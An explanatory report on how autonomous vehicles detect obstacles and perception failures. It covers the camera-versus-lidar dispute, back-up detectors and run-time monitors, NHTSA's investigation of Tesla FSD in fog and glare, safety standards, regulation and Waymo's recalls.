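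*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two separate subsystems that can each drive safely alone, rather than merging all sensors into one channel. The developer must then choose what the vehicle does when the subsystems disagree. If it brakes when either one reports an obstacle, it hits only obstacles that both miss, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it has few false alarms but misses nearly two obstacles in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 for a single subsystem.

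### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its production cars have no lidar, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. The same article lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation car. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) contrasts the "fool's errand" remark by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, with the view of Waymo's chief executive, who holds that camera-only systems cannot support fully autonomous driving, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*.

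Musk argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their data conflict with the camera's. The Openpilot crashes show that combining sensors can go wrong. But in the crash with the low confidence score, the radar was right, and using it would have prevented the collision. Removing the radar would have ended the conflict without correcting the camera's error. Musk's argument is stronger for a sensor that raises many false alarms.

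Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argues for using only cameras on grounds of cost. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reports his claim that they can provide safe, comfortable and economical autonomy, although experts have always insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps. A cheap system can go into more cars, and if it is safer than their drivers, it may prevent more deaths than a better one in a few thousand robotaxis. Whether it is safe enough without a driver is disputed.

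The third argument is that people drive by sight, so images must contain enough information for driving. This is true in conditions where people drive well. But a camera and its software do not match a human eye and brain in every respect, and people drive badly in the dark, when most American pedestrian deaths occur. The comparison therefore gives limited support to a developer who aims to do better than human drivers.

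Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, replies that cameras are extraordinary but not sufficient. Radar detects objects in dense fog, and lidar measures the shape of the surroundings. TecnoAndroid describes lidar's precision as "millimetre", though one lidar cited in *Perception Simplex* has an error of up to 2 cm, which is still small enough for braking. Waymo also uses its detailed maps as an input, which helps when visibility is poor. Musk considers such maps a mistake because roads change.

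Early in 2026, Musk maintained that Tesla's cameras could cope with night and strong glare. Later, according to DonanımHaber, he named detection in low light as one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, and gave cats as an example. Keeping the cars off the road late at night is a legitimate way to handle this, as long as the restriction stays in place. DonanımHaber also reports that a Waymo car, which uses lidar, has run over a cat, so lidar does not rule out such accidents.

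In the IIHS night trials, the camera-only Subaru did far better than two cars with radar, so good camera software can evidently beat a poor combination of camera and radar. The trials did not test whether adding radar would improve the Subaru's performance.

Waymo's low crash rate does not settle the dispute either, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in software, maps and places of operation. A direct test would be to record drives with every sensor, run the camera-only software on the recordings, and count both the dangerous obstacles that only lidar or radar detected and the false alarms that the extra sensors caused. A fair comparison of crash rates would need driverless fleets that operate on the same roads and publish their mileage. If a camera-only fleet had twice Waymo's rate of injury crashes, about 28 million miles from each fleet would probably be enough to show the difference.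 Detecting a rate 20 per cent higher would take about 500 million miles each. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's software in poor visibility may provide evidence on individual crashes sooner.

### A back-up detector with proven limits

A back-up channel can be much simpler than the main one because it does not need to identify an obstacle. The car should avoid it whether it is a wall, a cow or a parked van. Bansal and colleagues reduce the task to two outputs: the distance to the nearest point of the obstacle, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. A detection counts if it overestimates the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5 per cent and covers at least 75 per cent of the line.

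They chose Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of a neural network. The lidar's lasers are stacked vertically, and the software goes through each column of measured points from the bottom up. It assumes the lowest point is on the road and calculates the slope from each point to the next. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the upper point and every point above it as an obstacle.

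Suppose that one beam meets the road at 20 metres and the next two hit a box at 20.5 metres, 6 cm and 18 cm above the road. The slope to the lower point on the box is about 7 degrees, too small for the software to mark the box. The slope from there to the upper point is 90 degrees, so the software marks it. The proof generalises this example to any upright obstacle that two beams hit on a flat road. The slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, and the software cannot mistake the obstacle for road. With the lidar used for Waymo's public recordings, the lowest obstacle that the software is certain to find is under half a metre high at every distance up to 75 metres.

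Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small distance errors. But the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and the filtering could still discard a real obstacle.

They tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the 202 in those recordings. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were beyond the lidar's blind zone and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison passed 7,402 of these and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers checked the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place and ten to one vehicle that the software had split in two. That left no misses, but by the rule of three the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 2,500, even if every obstacle were an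 independent test, and many were the same vehicle in successive frames.

*Perception Simplex* connects this detector to the brakes. The main software drives, while the back-up layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the main software reports. If the main software has missed one that the car might hit, the back-up layer brakes. The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which they hid a stationary vehicle from the main software's output and varied the car's speed and distance from it. A third used the main software alone, a third added the back-up layer, and a third had the brakes on from the start. Below a calculated limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), the back-up layer did as well as braking from the start. Above it, there were more collisions.

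That limit assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the slowest measured computing times add up to 48 milliseconds. Using 48 milliseconds lowers the limit by only about 1 km/h, while the half-second delay used in earlier examples lowers it to 52 km/h.

The guarantee also has large gaps:

- It covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not apply to a pedestrian crossing the road.
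- It assumes that every laser pulse returns, which fog, dust, smoke, rain, glass and very dark surfaces can prevent.
- Narrow objects can fall between the beams. At 75 metres an obstacle must be 17 cm wide to be sure of a hit.
- Anything closer than 6.7 metres is below the lowest beam of the roof lidar and needs another sensor.
- It applies to obstacles above the ground, so it says nothing about ditches.

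The back-up layer also defers to the main software once that software has detected the obstacle, even if the car is about to hit it. The researchers note that hitting a deer, for example, may be better than swerving or braking in front of other traffic. The design would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber's software had detected the pedestrian.

### The price in false alarms

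A detector that can apply the brakes must raise very few false alarms. At ten scans a second, one false alarm in a million scans means needless braking about every 28 hours. If the detector waits for a second scan before braking, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres. As with the false stop signs, this removes most random errors but not those that persist. A garage ramp with a 20 per cent gradient rises at 11 degrees, just over the algorithm's threshold, and would look like an obstacle in every scan.

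*Perception Simplex* caused some extra braking even in a simple simulation with a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to reduce this by giving the back-up layer the lane boundaries found by the main neural network. If the main network misses an obstacle, the car brakes if the obstacle is in its own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in an adjacent lane, and otherwise ignores it. The back-up layer can also send the missed obstacle to the planner and request a new route before braking.

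Safety standards normally keep unverified neural-network output out of the back-up layer. The researchers prove that using this output there preserves the original guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. If both functions fail, the risk rises. In their model, if each fault has a 50 per cent chance of passing to the next stage, the chance of a dangerous result is 75 per cent without a back-up, 50 per cent with the original design and 62.5 per cent with the new one.

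How much this matters depends on how often both fail together, and the proof gives little reason to think that is rare. Lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could hide the lane markings and a pedestrian at once. The proof assumes correct lane detection and working sensors, and the researchers tested the lane-based design in daylight and clear weather on roads without traffic.

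### Weight, power and cost

A car can carry a dozen sensors, but each added sensor shortens a small drone's flight. Suppose a 1 kg drone hovers for 30 minutes on 150 watts and is then fitted with a 250 g lidar that uses 10 watts. Hovering power rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so the drone would need about 220 watts and fly for about 20 minutes. On a 10 kg drone, the extra weight would raise hovering power by less than 4 per cent.

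Lidar may not solve the drone's hardest problem, detecting thin wires, either. With the beam spacing of the Waymo lidar, a beam is certain to hit a vertical wire 1 cm thick only within about 4 metres, but a drone flying at 15 m/s needs 30 metres to stop. A second algorithm running on the same camera images adds almost no weight and can catch some software errors, but both algorithms fail in glare. The remaining option is often to fly more slowly or keep away from wires and people.

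For ground robots, price usually matters more than weight. A $1,000 lidar would add 2.5 per cent to the cost of a $40,000 car but 20 per cent to that of a $5,000 delivery robot (assumed prices). Slow robots can often use ultrasound instead, and warehouse carriers commonly have safety-rated laser scanners that stop them if someone comes too close. Weight and price rule out almost no sensor on a mining truck, but the dust it raises can block the view of both cameras and lidar, so radar is the more useful addition.

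## Detecting in operation that perception has failed

While the vehicle is moving, a run-time monitor checks whether the planner can rely on the perception output. It is needed for conditions that testing did not cover or that arise after the vehicle has set off, such as a fog bank on a motorway.

### What a monitor receives and does

A monitor receives data from the perception system, such as the camera image, the neural network's internal values, the list of detected objects or another sensor's readings. It calculates a score from this data and triggers a reaction if the score crosses a threshold. The reaction may be a warning, a lower speed, a switch to other software or a stop.

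Traditional monitors apply simple rules to sensor readings. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers can check such a rule completely, but they cannot write one for camera images, because no pixel value means "pedestrian". Braking fully for everything a laser detects would be too cautious for a car, which often needs only to slow a little for another vehicle. The monitor therefore has to check the neural network that interprets the images, and many monitors are neural networks themselves.

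Different causes of failure call for different monitors. A network can make ordinary mistakes on images similar to its training images. An image can contain an object the network has no label for, such as a dog on the road when the training labels did not include dogs. Fog or a damaged sensor can degrade the image. A familiar object can also look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or a person in a winter coat if the detector was trained on summer images.

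### Image quality and unfamiliar scenes

Image-quality checks measure properties such as brightness and noise and compare them with the values in normal images. Researchers have used them to find water drops in driving images. The checks work independently of the detector, and engineers can usually see why one raised an alarm. The checks cannot detect a problem when the image is sharp and well lit but shows something unusual, such as an overturned truck.

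An image-quality check also has to examine small areas of the image. In the camera assumed earlier, an adult 21 metres away covers about 44 by 150 pixels, or 0.3 per cent of an image with 1,080 rows. A patch of glare could hide the person completely and barely change the image's average brightness.

To detect unfamiliar scenes, engineers can train a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. It rebuilds images similar to its training images well and others badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar scene. However, the autoencoder and the obstacle detector may learn different features even when trained on the same images, so the autoencoder may accurately rebuild a scene that the obstacle detector cannot handle.

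Other monitors record which of the detector's internal units the training images activate, and raise an alarm when a new image activates a different combination. The result depends heavily on which layer of the network engineers monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for choosing one.

### The model's own uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the detector's confidence score, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular alternative, runs the network several times on the same image with randomly chosen units switched off each time. Outputs that vary widely between runs indicate high uncertainty.

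The repeated runs delay the result. If one run takes 30 milliseconds and the computer does 20 in succession (both figures are assumed), the result arrives after 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods that provably measure uncertainty correctly are too slow for real-time use, and the faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

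Uncertainty estimates attached to detected boxes also don't cover objects the detector misses. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, the monitor has no uncertainty to check. Methods that label every pixel avoid this because they produce a label and an uncertainty for the pixels that show the pedestrian.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

Real objects do not appear and disappear from one moment to the next, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a detection flickers. It can also check whether a bounding box has a plausible size for its position in the image, or whether the detections are compatible with the rules of the road.

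Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. A monitor that raised an alarm at the third change would have done so between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, when the SUV could still have stopped within Uber's braking limits. The monitor would also have raised alarms for harmless objects whose classification changed, so its designers would have had to limit it to objects near the car's path.

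Checks over time cannot reveal an object that the detector misses in every frame, so finding it requires another view of the scene. Some researchers have compared the objects detected in two cameras' images and treated a disagreement as a possible missed detection. Others have compared a network's labelled image with lidar measurements. The back-up lidar detector in *Perception Simplex* works similarly, and the landing system that checks whether four runway corners fit together applies the same idea to position. These checks are suited to verifying position and shape. For example, lidar can confirm that something is standing at the roadside, but usually not which traffic sign it is.

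Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors for an aircraft that taxis automatically. Ferreira and colleagues report that, in the situations simulated, the monitors prevented every case in which the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. In a separate comparison of monitors for image classifiers, Ferreira and other colleagues found that several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

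### How to score a monitor

The basic measures are the share of the detector's failures that trigger an alarm, the share of its correct outputs that trigger a false alarm, and the time left to act after an alarm.

Many studies report the share of failures a monitor catches when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of good images. At ten images a second, a monitor that rejects the other 5 per cent raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If each false alarm stopped the vehicle, and the operator would tolerate one needless stop in ten hours, the monitor could reject at most one good image in 360,000. A monitor that catches most failures at the usual threshold can catch almost none at a threshold that meets this limit.

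The choice of test images matters just as much. Researchers often mix familiar images with images from another source, and count every alarm on an unfamiliar image as correct. Ferreira and colleagues argue that testers should count the detector's actual errors, because a detector can handle many unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. The invented test below has 10,000 images. The monitor raises an alarm on 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the detector is right:

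| Images | Number | Detector wrong | Alarms | Detector errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,000 | 200 | 450 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 100 | 950 | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 1,400 | 105 |

The monitor flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. However, it catches only 35 per cent of the detector's errors, and in 1,295 of its 1,400 alarms the detector has made no error. Most of the errors it misses are ordinary ones on familiar images. An earlier benchmark that the survey cites found that most monitors for unfamiliar images also raise many false alarms and miss many errors.

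Like ordinary detection scores, a count of detector errors does not show how dangerous each error is. Testers can instead run the same simulated drives with and without the monitor, and count the crashes it prevents and the times it intervenes needlessly. Guérin and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, use three measures for this: safety gain (the danger the monitor removes), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability loss (the useful operation lost because of the monitor). Haq and colleagues, whom the survey cites, also found safety violations in simulated driving that they had not found by testing the network on images.

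The stopping distance determines how early a warning must come. Suppose a car is driving at 110 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and a supervising driver needs two seconds to react to an alert before braking at 7 m/s². The alert must come at least 128 metres, or 4.2 seconds, before the obstacle. If the driver is allowed to look away and needs ten seconds, it must come 372 metres before it. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, neither the camera nor the driver can see a stationary vehicle at those distances. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, because an alert triggered only when the car loses sight of a vehicle ahead will usually come too late.

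### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

NHTSA is investigating whether the "degradation detection system" works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. The degradation detection system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced it through a software update when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

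NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) says the investigation covers 2,410,002 cars and describes the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In one of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported that crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

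NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), published on 18 March 2026, presents the agency's findings from this stage and counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. By then the agency described the alleged defect as the monitor's failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

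Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. Tesla did not expect it to have made a difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The count also cannot be turned into a crash rate, because the distance driven with FSD in fog or glare is not known.

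On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is a more detailed stage of investigation, but not yet a finding that the cars are defective. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes it as often the last step before a recall.

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of what an assessor would need to judge the monitor:

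- the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed;
- the time from the moment an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and switches off;
- the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, with its thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data;
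- changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections;
- the monthly distance driven in each mode since July 2024.

A general crash rate would satisfy the last item, but the request does not require stating how much of that driving took place in poor visibility.

The letter also covers Tesla's 2024 change to its "FSD Degraded" alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its chime. A driver looking at the road may easily miss a silent message on the screen. A quieter alert is less irritating when it is false, but the letter does not give Tesla's reasons for the change, which NHTSA asks the company to explain. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

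NHTSA also requests the communications and test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection. The letter does not describe the document's contents, so the title is not evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's detailed answers are mostly not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Most of the published evidence therefore comes from the regulator.

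Musk has defended removing radar by saying that cameras became so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise, according to Jalopnik. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. If the method uses the sensor's raw signal, as the name suggests, it could preserve faint contrasts that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore detail in saturated pixels. The July letter asks for test results and for the software versions and cars that use the method.

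NHTSA also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements match what FSD can do. One is Tesla's claim that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A footnote on Tesla's website does state that the driver must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous. The agency's question is whether drivers who have read such claims will expect to have to take over in fog.

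Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, though the deadline could be extended. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way. As of December 2026, there was no public record of a recall over the visibility monitor or of a decision to close the case.

### Fallback manoeuvres

A correct alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle can then do something safe. If the detector misses an obstacle with probability p, the monitor catches a share c of these misses in time, and the fallback manoeuvre succeeds in a share s of those cases, the remaining risk is

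p × (1 − c × s)

If the miss rate is one in 1,000, the monitor catches 99 per cent of misses and the fallback manoeuvre works 99 per cent of the time, about two cases in 100,000 remain dangerous. That is twice the tolerable rate worked out earlier. About half of those cases come from the manoeuvre failing, so an assessor has to test it as thoroughly as the monitor.

A useful fallback must not depend on the function that has just failed:

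| Vehicle | Fallback manoeuvre | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a supervising driver | Alert the driver and hand over | An attentive driver, a clear alert and enough time |
| Driverless car | Slow down, then stop, preferably off the road | A usable view of the lane and the roadside |
| Drone with rotors | Hover, then land | A position estimate and clear ground below |
| Fixed-wing drone | Circle or fly to a landing site | A position estimate and clear airspace |
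| Warehouse carrier | Stop | Working brakes and a load that stays in place |

Some alarms don't require one of these manoeuvres. Software can sometimes remove haze from the image, switch to another sensor or examine a doubtful area at higher resolution. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest that a system unsure whether an object is a car or a truck could report it as a vehicle. That would usually be enough for braking. Such repairs take time, and a pedestrian may still be missing from a cleaned-up image, so the vehicle still needs a fallback manoeuvre.

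A car can also match its speed to what it can see. In the earlier fog example, the safe speed was 87 km/h for a pedestrian in black and 38 km/h for one in light grey. A monitor that estimates visibility could set the lower speed before the planner needs to react to a pedestrian. On a motorway, though, a car that suddenly slows to 38 km/h in fog may be hit from behind, so it has to slow gradually, and the driver may need to leave the motorway.

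Handing control to the driver fails if the driver is not paying attention. Digital Trends reports a crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing published shows that poor visibility played a part. If his account is true, an alert would have had to wake him before he could take over. According to Tesla's owner's manual, the camera that monitors the driver's eyes does not work in some conditions, including poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun is therefore a particular problem, because it can dazzle the road cameras when the driver is likely to be wearing sunglasses.

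Some cars have no driver to alert. Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no conventional pedals or steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). That inquiry concerns how Tesla certified the car and is separate from the visibility investigation. An alarm in such a car has to lead to a manoeuvre the car can carry out itself, and in fog the car must start slowing while it can still detect a safe place to stop.

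A drone has still fewer options. If its forward camera is blinded but a downward camera still tracks the ground, it can hover. If it has only inertial sensors left to estimate its position, the error can reach 10 metres in 20 seconds, as in the earlier example. Descending from 60 metres at 3 m/s takes 20 seconds, so the drone could land 10 metres from the intended spot. Alerting the remote pilot may not help either, because a pilot who relies on the drone's video sees the same glare or fog. A pilot who can see the drone directly is better able to help if the drone has a manual mode that does not need the cameras.

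In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), Guérin and colleagues tested monitors for a drone that uses a camera to choose an emergency landing zone. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Guérin's team combined Monte Carlo dropout, a higher-resolution look at parts of the scene, and a hierarchy of object classes. The team scored the safety of each landing zone to compare the system's choices with and without the monitors. Such monitors help when the camera still delivers a usable image but the network may have misread it. In thick fog, the drone needs a landing site chosen before the flight and a way to reach it without the camera.

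## Assessment of road vehicles

Road vehicles travel fast and close to people. A pedestrian standing one metre from the edge of a lane can step into it in 0.7 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres, about half its stopping distance. A car that had to be able to stop for everyone who might step out could not drive through a town at that speed. The software therefore has to predict who will step out, and an assessor has to judge how often it may be wrong.

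Traffic rules make most of these predictions easier, but situations such as a stopped school bus, a row of cones or an officer waving cars to a halt temporarily override the usual rules. Four of the recalls Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 concern such situations.

Road fleets are also large, and the cars in each fleet run nearly the same software. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur twice a week across the fleet, while a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it once in 77 years. After learning that one Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus, NHTSA concluded from the mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. A software update can spread a correction or a new fault to the whole fleet within weeks.

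### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose that a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat. Four documents cover different reasons why that might happen:

| Document | Cause it covers | What the assessor should receive |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | A camera cable breaks, or the code contains a mistake | Hazard analysis, safety goals, hardware failure calculations, test reports |
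| ISO 21448 (2022) | Every part works, but the coat blends into the road | List of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, acceptance criteria, test results, plan for monitoring cars in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The training images contain too few dark coats | Requirements for the learned component and its data, test results, an argument that links them |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | The developer never considered the case, or assumed another team had | A complete safety case and an independent assessment of it |

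ISO 26262 assigns hazards integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. In a driverless car nobody on board can brake, so hazards that a driver could have controlled move to a higher level. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that violate the safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Someone independent of the development team then checks whether the work achieved its purpose.

An assessor using ISO 21448 starts from situations rather than parts. The developer sorts these situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then tries to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. The developer uses targeted tests for known hazards, such as the night trials described earlier, and driving and simulation for unknown ones, with a target for how much must be completed without dangerous behaviour. The standard leaves the developer to choose and justify that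 target, so the assessor has to check the reasoning behind it as well as whether the car met it.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with requirements for components that learn their behaviour from data, such as the network in the earlier stop-sign example.

UL 4600, a standard from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must address each topic in the standard's long lists or explain why it does not apply. The standard sets no pass marks and prescribes no particular road test, but it requires measurements in service to check whether the argument still holds. If a safety case claims that cars stay out of closed lanes, for example, the developer should count every entry, including those that end without a collision.

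The four documents overlap, and a company can meet the formal requirements of all of them while relying on a weak assumption. An assessor can check whether a list of triggering conditions includes the known ones, but not whether it is complete. Developers therefore need evidence from cars in use and someone with the authority to act on it.

### Who judges the evidence

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal agency approves a car before sale. The standards cover areas including brakes, lamps and crash protection, and FMVSS 127 will add automatic emergency braking. None tests whether an automated driving system as a whole perceives the road well enough. NHTSA can investigate after problems appear, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and correct it free of charge. This is a recall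 even if the correction is an over-the-air software update.

Tesla's Cybercab shows how little of this process concerns perception. On the day the cars entered service, NHTSA opened an audit query, which examines how a company met its obligations, covering an estimated 1,000 of them. The agency wants to see the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption for cars that do not comply, normally limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, but Tesla certified full compliance. Even if NHTSA accepts all of Tesla's decisions, that will not show the distance at which the cameras can detect a pedestrian at night.

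California requires permission before driverless cars carry passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating conditions, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The DMV approved wider operating conditions for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and the company then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The DMV can also change a permit at short notice.

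Elsewhere, an authority generally judges the evidence before the vehicle goes into use:

| Place | Who judges | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority, helped by a technical testing body | Rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, adopted for small series of up to 1,500 a year per type |
| Countries using UN vehicle regulations | A national authority, whose approvals the other countries accept | Level 3 lane keeping since 2021; wider rules adopted in June 2026 and expected to take effect in January 2027 |
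| United Kingdom | The government, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Secondary rules still to complete; full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry for vehicle models, with other authorities controlling road use | Pilot programme since November 2023; first two Level 3 models approved conditionally in December 2025 |

In the EU, the manufacturer submits its safety analysis and test results, and the authority audits the company's safety management and runs its own tests. The manufacturer must also report on the vehicles once they are in use. The new UN rules take a similar approach, combining audits, track and road tests, simulation and in-service monitoring. Their drafters prepared parallel texts, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

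The British Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a named company responsible for how each car drives. In 2025 the government brought forward small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026. China's first two Level 3 approvals covered much narrower conditions than those a robotaxi operates in. They allowed one model to drive itself at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h, on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

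Approval before sale gives someone outside the manufacturer a chance to find weaknesses in its safety argument before anyone is hurt. But the authority examines one version of the software in a sample of situations, and the manufacturer may replace that version within weeks. UN rules on software updates therefore require manufacturers to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved, but the quality of that assessment depends on how well the manufacturer understands the change.

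### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall reports provide an unusually detailed record of failures that its own assessment missed. The company owns all the affected cars and can look up which software each one ran. The table lists seven recalls:

| Problem | Date of report | Systems covered | Events described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poles | June 2024 | 672 | One collision |
| Chains and gates | May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
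| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | One car drove on into flood water |
| Freeway work zones | July 2026 (recall decided in June) | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents |
| Officers directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision |

The November figure of 4,488 vehicles for each recall comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents. A report cited by The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated systems, gives 3,871. This is the same number as in the earlier work-zone recall, so the reporter probably carried over the older figure.

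Waymo did not report a broken part in any of these cases. An analysis of hardware faults under ISO 26262 would have found nothing, and nearly all the failures fall under ISO 21448.

### Poles, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

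The software detected the pole but misjudged it, so the failure was one of interpretation, and the map did not protect against it. An image test would have counted the pole as detected. The guide-word method described earlier could have exposed the problem, because applying "less" to the damage score leads to a solid object that the planner treats as harmless. A track trial with a bare pole would have exposed it only if the testers had also removed the road edge from the map.

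At least two of the four conditions tend to occur together, because alleys often have poles, no kerb and little else to avoid. All four therefore probably coincide more often than once in 10,000 pull-overs, which would be the rate if each held independently in one pull-over out of ten. Waymo updated both the software and the map by 6 June, four days before it filed the report.

The collisions with chains and gates had gone on much longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency of nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but does not say how many involved each.

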